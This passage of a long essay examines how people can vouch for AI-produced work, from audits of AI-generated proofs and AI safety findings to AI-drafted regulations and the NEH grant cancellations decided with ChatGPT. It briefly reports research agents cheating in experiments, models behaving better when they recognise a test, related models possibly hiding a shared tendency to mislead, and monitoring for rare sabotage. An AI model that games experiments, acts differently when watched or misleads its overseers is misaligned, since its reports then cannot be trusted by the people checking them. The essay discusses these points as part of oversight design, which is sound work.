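*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines how well people had checked an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, published on 1 August with Lean proofs. It covers 18 reports. Each result had at least one report, but three had only one. No confirmed serious error in a main result remained, but the reports varied in depth. One reviewer recalculated a key constant and accepted the structure of the argument, but did not rederive every estimate. Another found steps in the eighth result too compressed to verify and asked for a major revision.

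The audit uses three labels for the roles of people and AI in a review:

| Label | Who did the review |
|---|---|
| H | A person, with no disclosed material help from generative AI |
| HA | A person, with disclosed material help from AI |
| AH | AI produced or led the analysis, and a person independently checked it, adopted it and took responsibility |

Sienicki and Sienicki leave a report unlabelled if the records don't show which of these applies. They also define a human-accountable assessment as one whose final judgement belongs to an identifiable person who has checked the mathematics "to a depth adequate for that judgment". This is a good definition because it requires both responsibility and examination. A reviewer who has recalculated one constant can vouch for the constant but not for the whole theorem. The lawyer who approved a complaint after four seconds was identifiable, but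 he could not have checked it closely enough to meet this definition.

The audit isn't independent, since its authors contributed to the reports they assess, and they used AI to help write it. They also describe a mistake in their earlier review of the sixth result. Software extracting text from a PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. They therefore reported an error in the proof, but withdrew the objection when they saw the original page.

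### Why safety findings are harder to vouch for

Safety researchers have no equivalent of Lean. A model's score on a deception test is only a proxy for how honest it will be with users. Experts also often disagree about the quality of research. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a leading AI conference had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

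Many safety findings are also claims that something doesn't happen. If testers see no misbehaviour in n conversations, they can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n (the rule of three), so they would need about three million clean conversations to show a rate below one in a million. Those conversations would have to resemble real use, and a model may behave better if it recognises a test. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made their larger target models more likely to recognise one. They also cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026), which argues that automated researchers can be dangerous on hard-to-supervise tasks because flawed human judgement lets their errors through.

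A safety finding applies to one version of a model, with particular instructions and tools, so unlike a correct proof, it may not hold after these change. Chen and colleagues, for example, did not test whether their improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. A researcher who signs a safety finding should therefore name the version she tested and say which changes would require new tests.

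The signer often works for the company whose model she is studying, and she may own shares that would lose value if she delayed a launch. The study of automated researchers has three authors, two of whom list an Anthropic affiliation. They reported the agents' cheating and the weaknesses of their human comparison, so a conflict of interest doesn't necessarily make research dishonest. But a safety researcher has no professional licence to lose, and usually her employer could release the model without her signature. In Kraakman's terms, she isn't a gatekeeper unless the company needs her consent.

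Finally, the AI system that does the research may closely resemble the one it is studying. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive, but related models tend to share errors. If both models had learned the same subtle tendency to mislead people, the first might never propose a test that would reveal it in the second. Unlike a faulty proof, the research would then contain no faulty step for a reviewer to find. Kirgis and colleagues provide some evidence against this concern. They saw agents give up attractive claims when experiments contradicted them, which a system bent on flattering results wouldn't do.

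### Who approves a risk report

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the tests it ran and the safeguards it applied. Some developers also write risk reports, which argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. The main developers' policies say who makes the decision:

| Developer and policy | Who decides |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | The chief executive or someone he designates, after advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. A board committee can review the decision |
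| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 versions) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025 versions) | An internal governance body |

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and built the new version around regular risk reports.

Under these policies, the people in charge approve a decision using evidence that others prepared, but they don't have to certify that they examined the experiments. American law is stricter about company accounts. Since 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company have had to certify personally that they reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue statement.

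California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives the company a reason to be careful, but it does not require a named executive to say that she read the evidence.

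System cards don't always reveal how much of the work AI did. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers weeks, but the 81-page system card didn't mention this. Developers could fix this with little effort by labelling each chapter of a system card with a code such as H, HA or AH.

### What outside reviewers add

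An outside reviewer's career doesn't depend on the developer. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work. METR agreed with the main conclusion but not with every argument for it. Readers learned more than they would have from a simple approval, because they could see which arguments METR found weak.

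Developers have since promised outsiders more access. In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators within it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could learn about tests that researchers abandoned or results they left out. But they would depend on the company for access, and working beside its staff every day might make them reluctant to criticise it. Their attestations would be worth more if they could publish a disagreement without the company's permission.

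Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of large AI developers. An audit of whether a company followed its own safety policy is a process attestation, so it can't show that the company's risk reports are right. It would still be useful, since a company that skips its own procedures probably has other problems.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor may also hesitate to upset a company that can replace it, as with Arthur Andersen and Enron.

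None of these arrangements adds many expert hours. Suppose a developer admits five evaluators who each have 1,600 hours a year, and repeating a study takes 40 hours. Together they could repeat 200 studies a year. The automated researchers produced 1,601 methods for a single paper, so the evaluators, like the engineer, would have to choose what to check.

### Matching the check to the claim

A risk report may draw on hundreds of AI-run studies, but its conclusion usually depends on far fewer. A person, rather than the AI system that did the research, can identify those studies by asking of each one whether the decision to release the model would change if the study were wrong.

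The claims in a report then need different kinds of checks:

| Claim | What people should do before someone signs it |
|---|---|
| The model can't substantially help someone build a biological weapon | Design and run the decisive tests themselves |
| This training method reduces deception on these tests | Read the code and rerun the winning method |
| Agents cheated in fewer than 1% of the other experiments | Read a random sample in full |
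| A monitor approved all code before it ran | Have an auditor compare the logs |
| The model will behave well in situations that nobody has tested | State an opinion and give reasons |

The first claim needs full human replication because a mistake could kill many people. Running the AI's code again would only confirm that it gives the same answer. People need to write their own tests, ideally before they read the AI's paper, so they don't miss the same things the AI missed. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, 40 hours of work on each of 20 decisive studies would cost $120,000, which a large developer can easily afford. Finding enough qualified people would be harder.

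The second claim takes less work to check because the test is fixed and anyone with the code can repeat it. The signer should say that the method improved these scores and leave open how far the improvement carries over to ordinary use.

A sample can support the third claim. In the study of automated researchers, the monitor found no cheating in 1,562 of the 1,601 records. Finding none in a random sample of 299 of those 1,562 would put the rate of missed cheating below 1%, or about 15 records, provided that the reviewers could recognise cheating.

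Sampling would be almost useless for finding rare sabotage among Anthropic's 50 to 100 million weekly transcripts. The company could instead plant dangerous transcripts, and a person could vouch for the share its monitor caught. The fourth claim needs only good records, and an auditor could check it without understanding the research.

Nobody can verify the last claim by testing, because it concerns situations the tests don't cover. A safety researcher can still give her honest opinion, as an expert witness does, and it may be the best guidance available. Readers should be able to see that it is an opinion, which model it is about, and who pays her.

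## Signing off AI-produced policy analysis

After safety researchers give their opinion, a minister or agency head may still have to decide what to do about it. She will usually rely on a policy analysis, which sets out the options, estimates their effects and often recommends one.

People sign policy analysis in different ways. A British minister who proposes a regulation has traditionally signed its impact assessment, an estimate of the costs and benefits, to declare that she has read it and thinks it gives "a reasonable view of the likely costs, benefits and impact" of the main options. In the United States, an agency head or deputy signs a new rule along with its preamble, which explains the agency's reasons and answers the public's comments, but she doesn't have to declare that she has read it. Civil servants put their names to confidential advice that perhaps only the minister and her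 staff will see. Think-tank researchers risk their reputations when they put their names to a report, but they have no professional licence to lose.

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to an Australian government department. An academic had noticed references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used a generative AI model for some of the work. It corrected the report, and the department said the recommendations had not changed. To tell whether the recommendations had depended on the invented sources, and so should have been reconsidered, a reader would have to separate the parts of the analysis.

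### The parts of a cost-benefit analysis

Suppose an agency wants to require a braking device on new trucks, and an AI system drafts the analysis. Manufacturers sell 200,000 trucks a year and the device costs $500, so equipping one year's trucks costs $100 million. Without the device, crashes involving those trucks would kill 20 people a year for ten years. The device would prevent 5% of the deaths, or one a year. The draft values each life saved at $13 million and discounts future benefits by 3% a year, so that later benefits count for less. The total benefit is

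$13 million × (1 − 1.03^−10) / 0.03 = $111 million

The benefits exceed the costs, so the rule passes. At a discount rate of 7%, the same benefits are worth only $91 million, and the rule fails. In 2003 guidance, the US government told agencies to show results at both rates.

| Part of the analysis | In the example | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Source facts | Trucks sold, price of the device, deaths a year | Check the decisive ones and sample the rest |
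| Calculations | The discounted total | Check all of them, with software |
| Modelling assumptions | The device prevents 5% of deaths | Judge them, and test how much they matter |
| Weights | $13 million per life, truck owners' costs against other people's safety | Decide them |

A real analysis may cite hundreds of figures, but only a few could change its conclusion. Here the device's price is one of them, because at 3% the rule fails if the device costs more than about $555. Someone should compare that figure with manufacturers' quotes.

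Nobody can look up the 5% in the same way, or verify it before the trucks are on the road. An engineer can judge from trials of similar devices whether it is plausible, and an analyst can show that at 4% the benefits fall to $89 million.

The weights in a policy analysis depend partly on value judgements. Economists can estimate how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, but whether a government should value lives that way is a political question. Whether a dollar should count the same for a small haulier as for a large one is also political. The discount rate is partly a forecast of what investments will earn and partly a judgement about how much the future matters.

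An AI draft can present political choices in the same confident tone as facts. If it states that costs exceed benefits "at the standard rate of 7%", the choice of how much weight to give future costs and benefits looks like arithmetic, and an official who proofreads the sentence will find nothing wrong with it. She would do better to set such weights before the system starts drafting, or to make it list each one and show the results under alternative weights.

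### Drafts in twenty minutes

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals. According to meeting notes, its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, "We want good enough." He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and thought Gemini's part should take no more than 20 minutes.

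At a demonstration the month before, more than 100 employees heard that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. One employee recalled that the sample document seemed to lack the text of the regulation. The presenter wasn't very worried about invented content because staff would catch it, and one employee concluded that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". Proofreading might catch a wrong figure, but it is a poor way to check an assumption or a weight. The department also had fewer people to proofread, since it had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, after Donald Trump returned to office.

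The report relies on meeting notes and anonymous staff, and the department did not comment. The department had reportedly already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. But two senior technology officials doubted its claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

Other agencies have adopted such tools. The Treasury has reported one that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The housing department and the CFPB have used a tool called SweetREX. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, points out that agencies often buy AI systems through quick commercial deals without a thorough transparency audit, so officials may be unable to explain the tool they relied on.

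So far, faster drafting doesn't seem to have led to a large increase in rules. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led, had proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. But after the Transportation news, another Notice & Comment post observed that the expected surge in submissions for White House review had yet to appear. Later stages may be holding the drafts back, as with the software developers who wrote far more code but released only a little more.

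In a British government trial of Microsoft's Copilot, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day on tasks such as drafting. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Neither result shows whether advice to ministers got better or worse.

The government also built a tool called Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes. In a first trial, on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, the evaluators compared the themes the tool assigned with those human reviewers chose. They reported an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 would mean that the tool assigned every theme the reviewers did and no others. If the reviewers saw the tool's choices first, some of this agreement may have come from reviewers deferring to the tool.

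Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all carefully. They could have checked a useful sample, but a minister who says that experts checked the results should say what kind of check it was.

### What courts ask of the person who signs

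Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an American agency must generally publish a proposed rule, take comments and justify the final version, and judges can set aside a rule that is arbitrary or capricious. A critic of the Transportation plan notes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) that this review can be rigorous in practice, with courts checking rules for errors of fact and logic.

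American courts ask little of an official who signs a decision that others prepared, largely because of a dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards. Traders complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had cut their maximum rates without hearing or reading the evidence. In Morgan v. United States (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that he must consider the evidence. Assistants could gather it, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it. The Secretary later testified that he had dipped into the bulky record and read the traders' briefs. When the case returned in 1941, the Court said that nobody should have questioned him about this, because courts don't examine how judges reach their decisions either.

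Courts also assume that officials have done their duty unless there is clear evidence that they haven't, which is called the presumption of regularity. In 1974 a federal appeals court refused to let opponents of complicated vitamin regulations question the new head of the Food and Drug Administration, who had signed them within two weeks of taking office. The opponents argued that he couldn't have studied the enormous record, but the court said he could rely on his staff.

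English law reaches a similar result through different reasoning. Since Carltona v Commissioners of Works (1943), civil servants have been able to take most decisions in a minister's name. But in a 2005 case about a ban on a herbal remedy, the Court of Appeal held that a minister who decides personally can't claim to have considered everything her officials know, only what they actually told her.

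These rules developed when department staff always did the analysis, and it is debatable whether they should still apply when an AI system does it. A court that reviews only the written reasons can review an AI system's reasons too, and a sound justification is sound whoever drafted it. Judges also don't have time to question every agency head.

But the 1936 decision allowed the Secretary to rely on subordinates because they were competent to analyse evidence. If staff only proofread an AI system's analysis, nobody has appraised the evidence, and courts will presume an examination that never happened. Agencies must also defend a rule on the grounds they relied on when they made it. If an official chose the result first and had an AI system write a persuasive explanation afterwards, the reasons may be excellent, but they aren't the ones she acted on. A court would struggle to detect this from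 the document alone.

The deference should therefore depend on evidence that someone competent appraised the analysis. An agency could provide that evidence by stating in the record who checked the decisive facts, who judged the assumptions and who decided how much weight to give each consideration. This would not require exposing the official's private thoughts.

### A signature that somebody else typed

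No court seems to have settled this question for a regulation, but a ruling on cancelled research grants comes close. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities told more than 1,400 recipients that it had terminated their grants, in letters bearing the signature of its acting chairman, Michael McDonald. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) described how the decisions were really made.

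Two DOGE employees with no experience administering grants had taken over the selection. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked it to say in under 120 characters whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He didn't define DEI, and neither man read the applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a project on Chinese American veterans and no for one involving veterans in West Texas.

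The definition of DEI was like a weight in the cost-benefit table. It determined which scholarship the government would stop supporting, and an official should have decided it. Fox didn't define the term, which left much of that choice to the model.

McDonald objected to some cancellations but told DOGE "it's your decision", and the two men overruled him. He testified that nobody had told him about ChatGPT and that he hadn't typed the signature on the letters. That signature gave the recipients no reason to think he had considered their grants.

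The government's first official record of the decision contained 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. McMahon ordered the government to complete the record, and it added about 3,700 more documents. She ruled in May 2026 that the terminations violated the rights to free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government could not blame ChatGPT, because when it adopts AI-generated classifications, they become "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

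She did not rule on how much an agency head must read. The case also concerned grants rather than a regulation, and the evidence was unusually stark. Its most useful lesson for rulemaking may be that an agency can't safely leave prompts and outputs out of the record if they helped it decide. Without them, a court may be unable to tell whose reasoning it is reviewing.

### When AI-written comments meet AI-written replies

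An agency must respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, which roughly means those that would require a change to the rule if they were right, no matter how many people raise them. In Ohio v. EPA (2024), the Supreme Court blocked an air-pollution rule while litigation continued because the EPA probably hadn't adequately answered one concern that commenters had raised.

Mass comments predate language models. The Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many of the fake comments repeated the same wording, which made them easy to group. AI can word every comment differently, and it can also produce hundreds of technical objections that each appear to need an answer.

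Agencies have started to use AI too. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analyses comments with a generative tool. It also cites former officials who warn that courts may overturn actions associated with AI.

Suppose 100,000 comments contain 50 significant points, each made only once. If a tool has an independent 5% chance of missing each point, it has only about an 8% chance of finding all 50. A small random sample of the comments would probably contain none of them, though it could still show whether the tool summarises public opinion fairly. To test for missed points, agencies could instead plant significant points among the comments, or have different tools search for arguments that fit none of the existing themes.

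If an AI system drafts the replies to a public consultation, an objection and its answer can both enter the record without anyone having thought about either. The answer may still be correct, but consultation is supposed to give officials a chance to change their minds, and a system told to defend the proposal won't give them that chance. A person should at least read one good version of every distinct argument and decide whether it changes the rule. This is feasible because the number of distinct arguments grows more slowly than the number of letters, though AI-generated objections will add more arguments to read.

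### Responsibility without understanding

One could object that this expects too much of a minister's signature. Ministers have always signed papers they hadn't read. The signature lets the public know whom to blame, and Parliament or the voters can remove ministers whether or not they understood the analysis. In 1954 Britain's agriculture minister, Sir Thomas Dugdale, resigned after an inquiry criticised how his officials had handled a piece of farmland, Crichel Down. Historians dispute how much he knew and whether his own party forced him out, but he accepted responsibility for their work. On this view, AI changes little. A signature can be worth having for democratic reasons even if it doesn't guarantee that the analysis is sound, because without it there might be nobody to answer for the rule.

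The opposing view is that responsibility means little if officials don't understand what they sign. A minister who can't explain why the rule uses 7% can apologise or resign, but she can't defend the choice or learn much from being wrong. Removing her doesn't help much if her successor signs the next draft without understanding it either. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, argues that agencies should use language models only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review the output. Skerry (2026), writing for the campaign group Public Citizen, goes further and opposes any use of AI in rulemaking.

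The first view is right that a minister needn't recalculate anything, because her analysts can check the facts and sums and sign for them. But this arrangement works only if the person whose name is on the document made the decision. Someone else chose the grants in the document that carried McDonald's name, so blaming him for the choice would have been a mistake.

The second view is most persuasive about the weights. Voters choose governments partly for how they balance one group's interests against another's, and an analyst has no mandate to make that choice for them, let alone an AI system. If a minister doesn't know that the draft contains such a choice, she hasn't made it, even if she signs the draft.

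For the braking rule, she could sign something like this: "I chose the 3% rate and the value of $13 million per life. At 7% the costs would exceed the benefits. My analysts checked the sales, price and crash figures, and the 5% is their best estimate." She would need perhaps an hour to understand this statement well enough to defend it, and an opponent who prefers 7% would know to ask her why she chose 3%.
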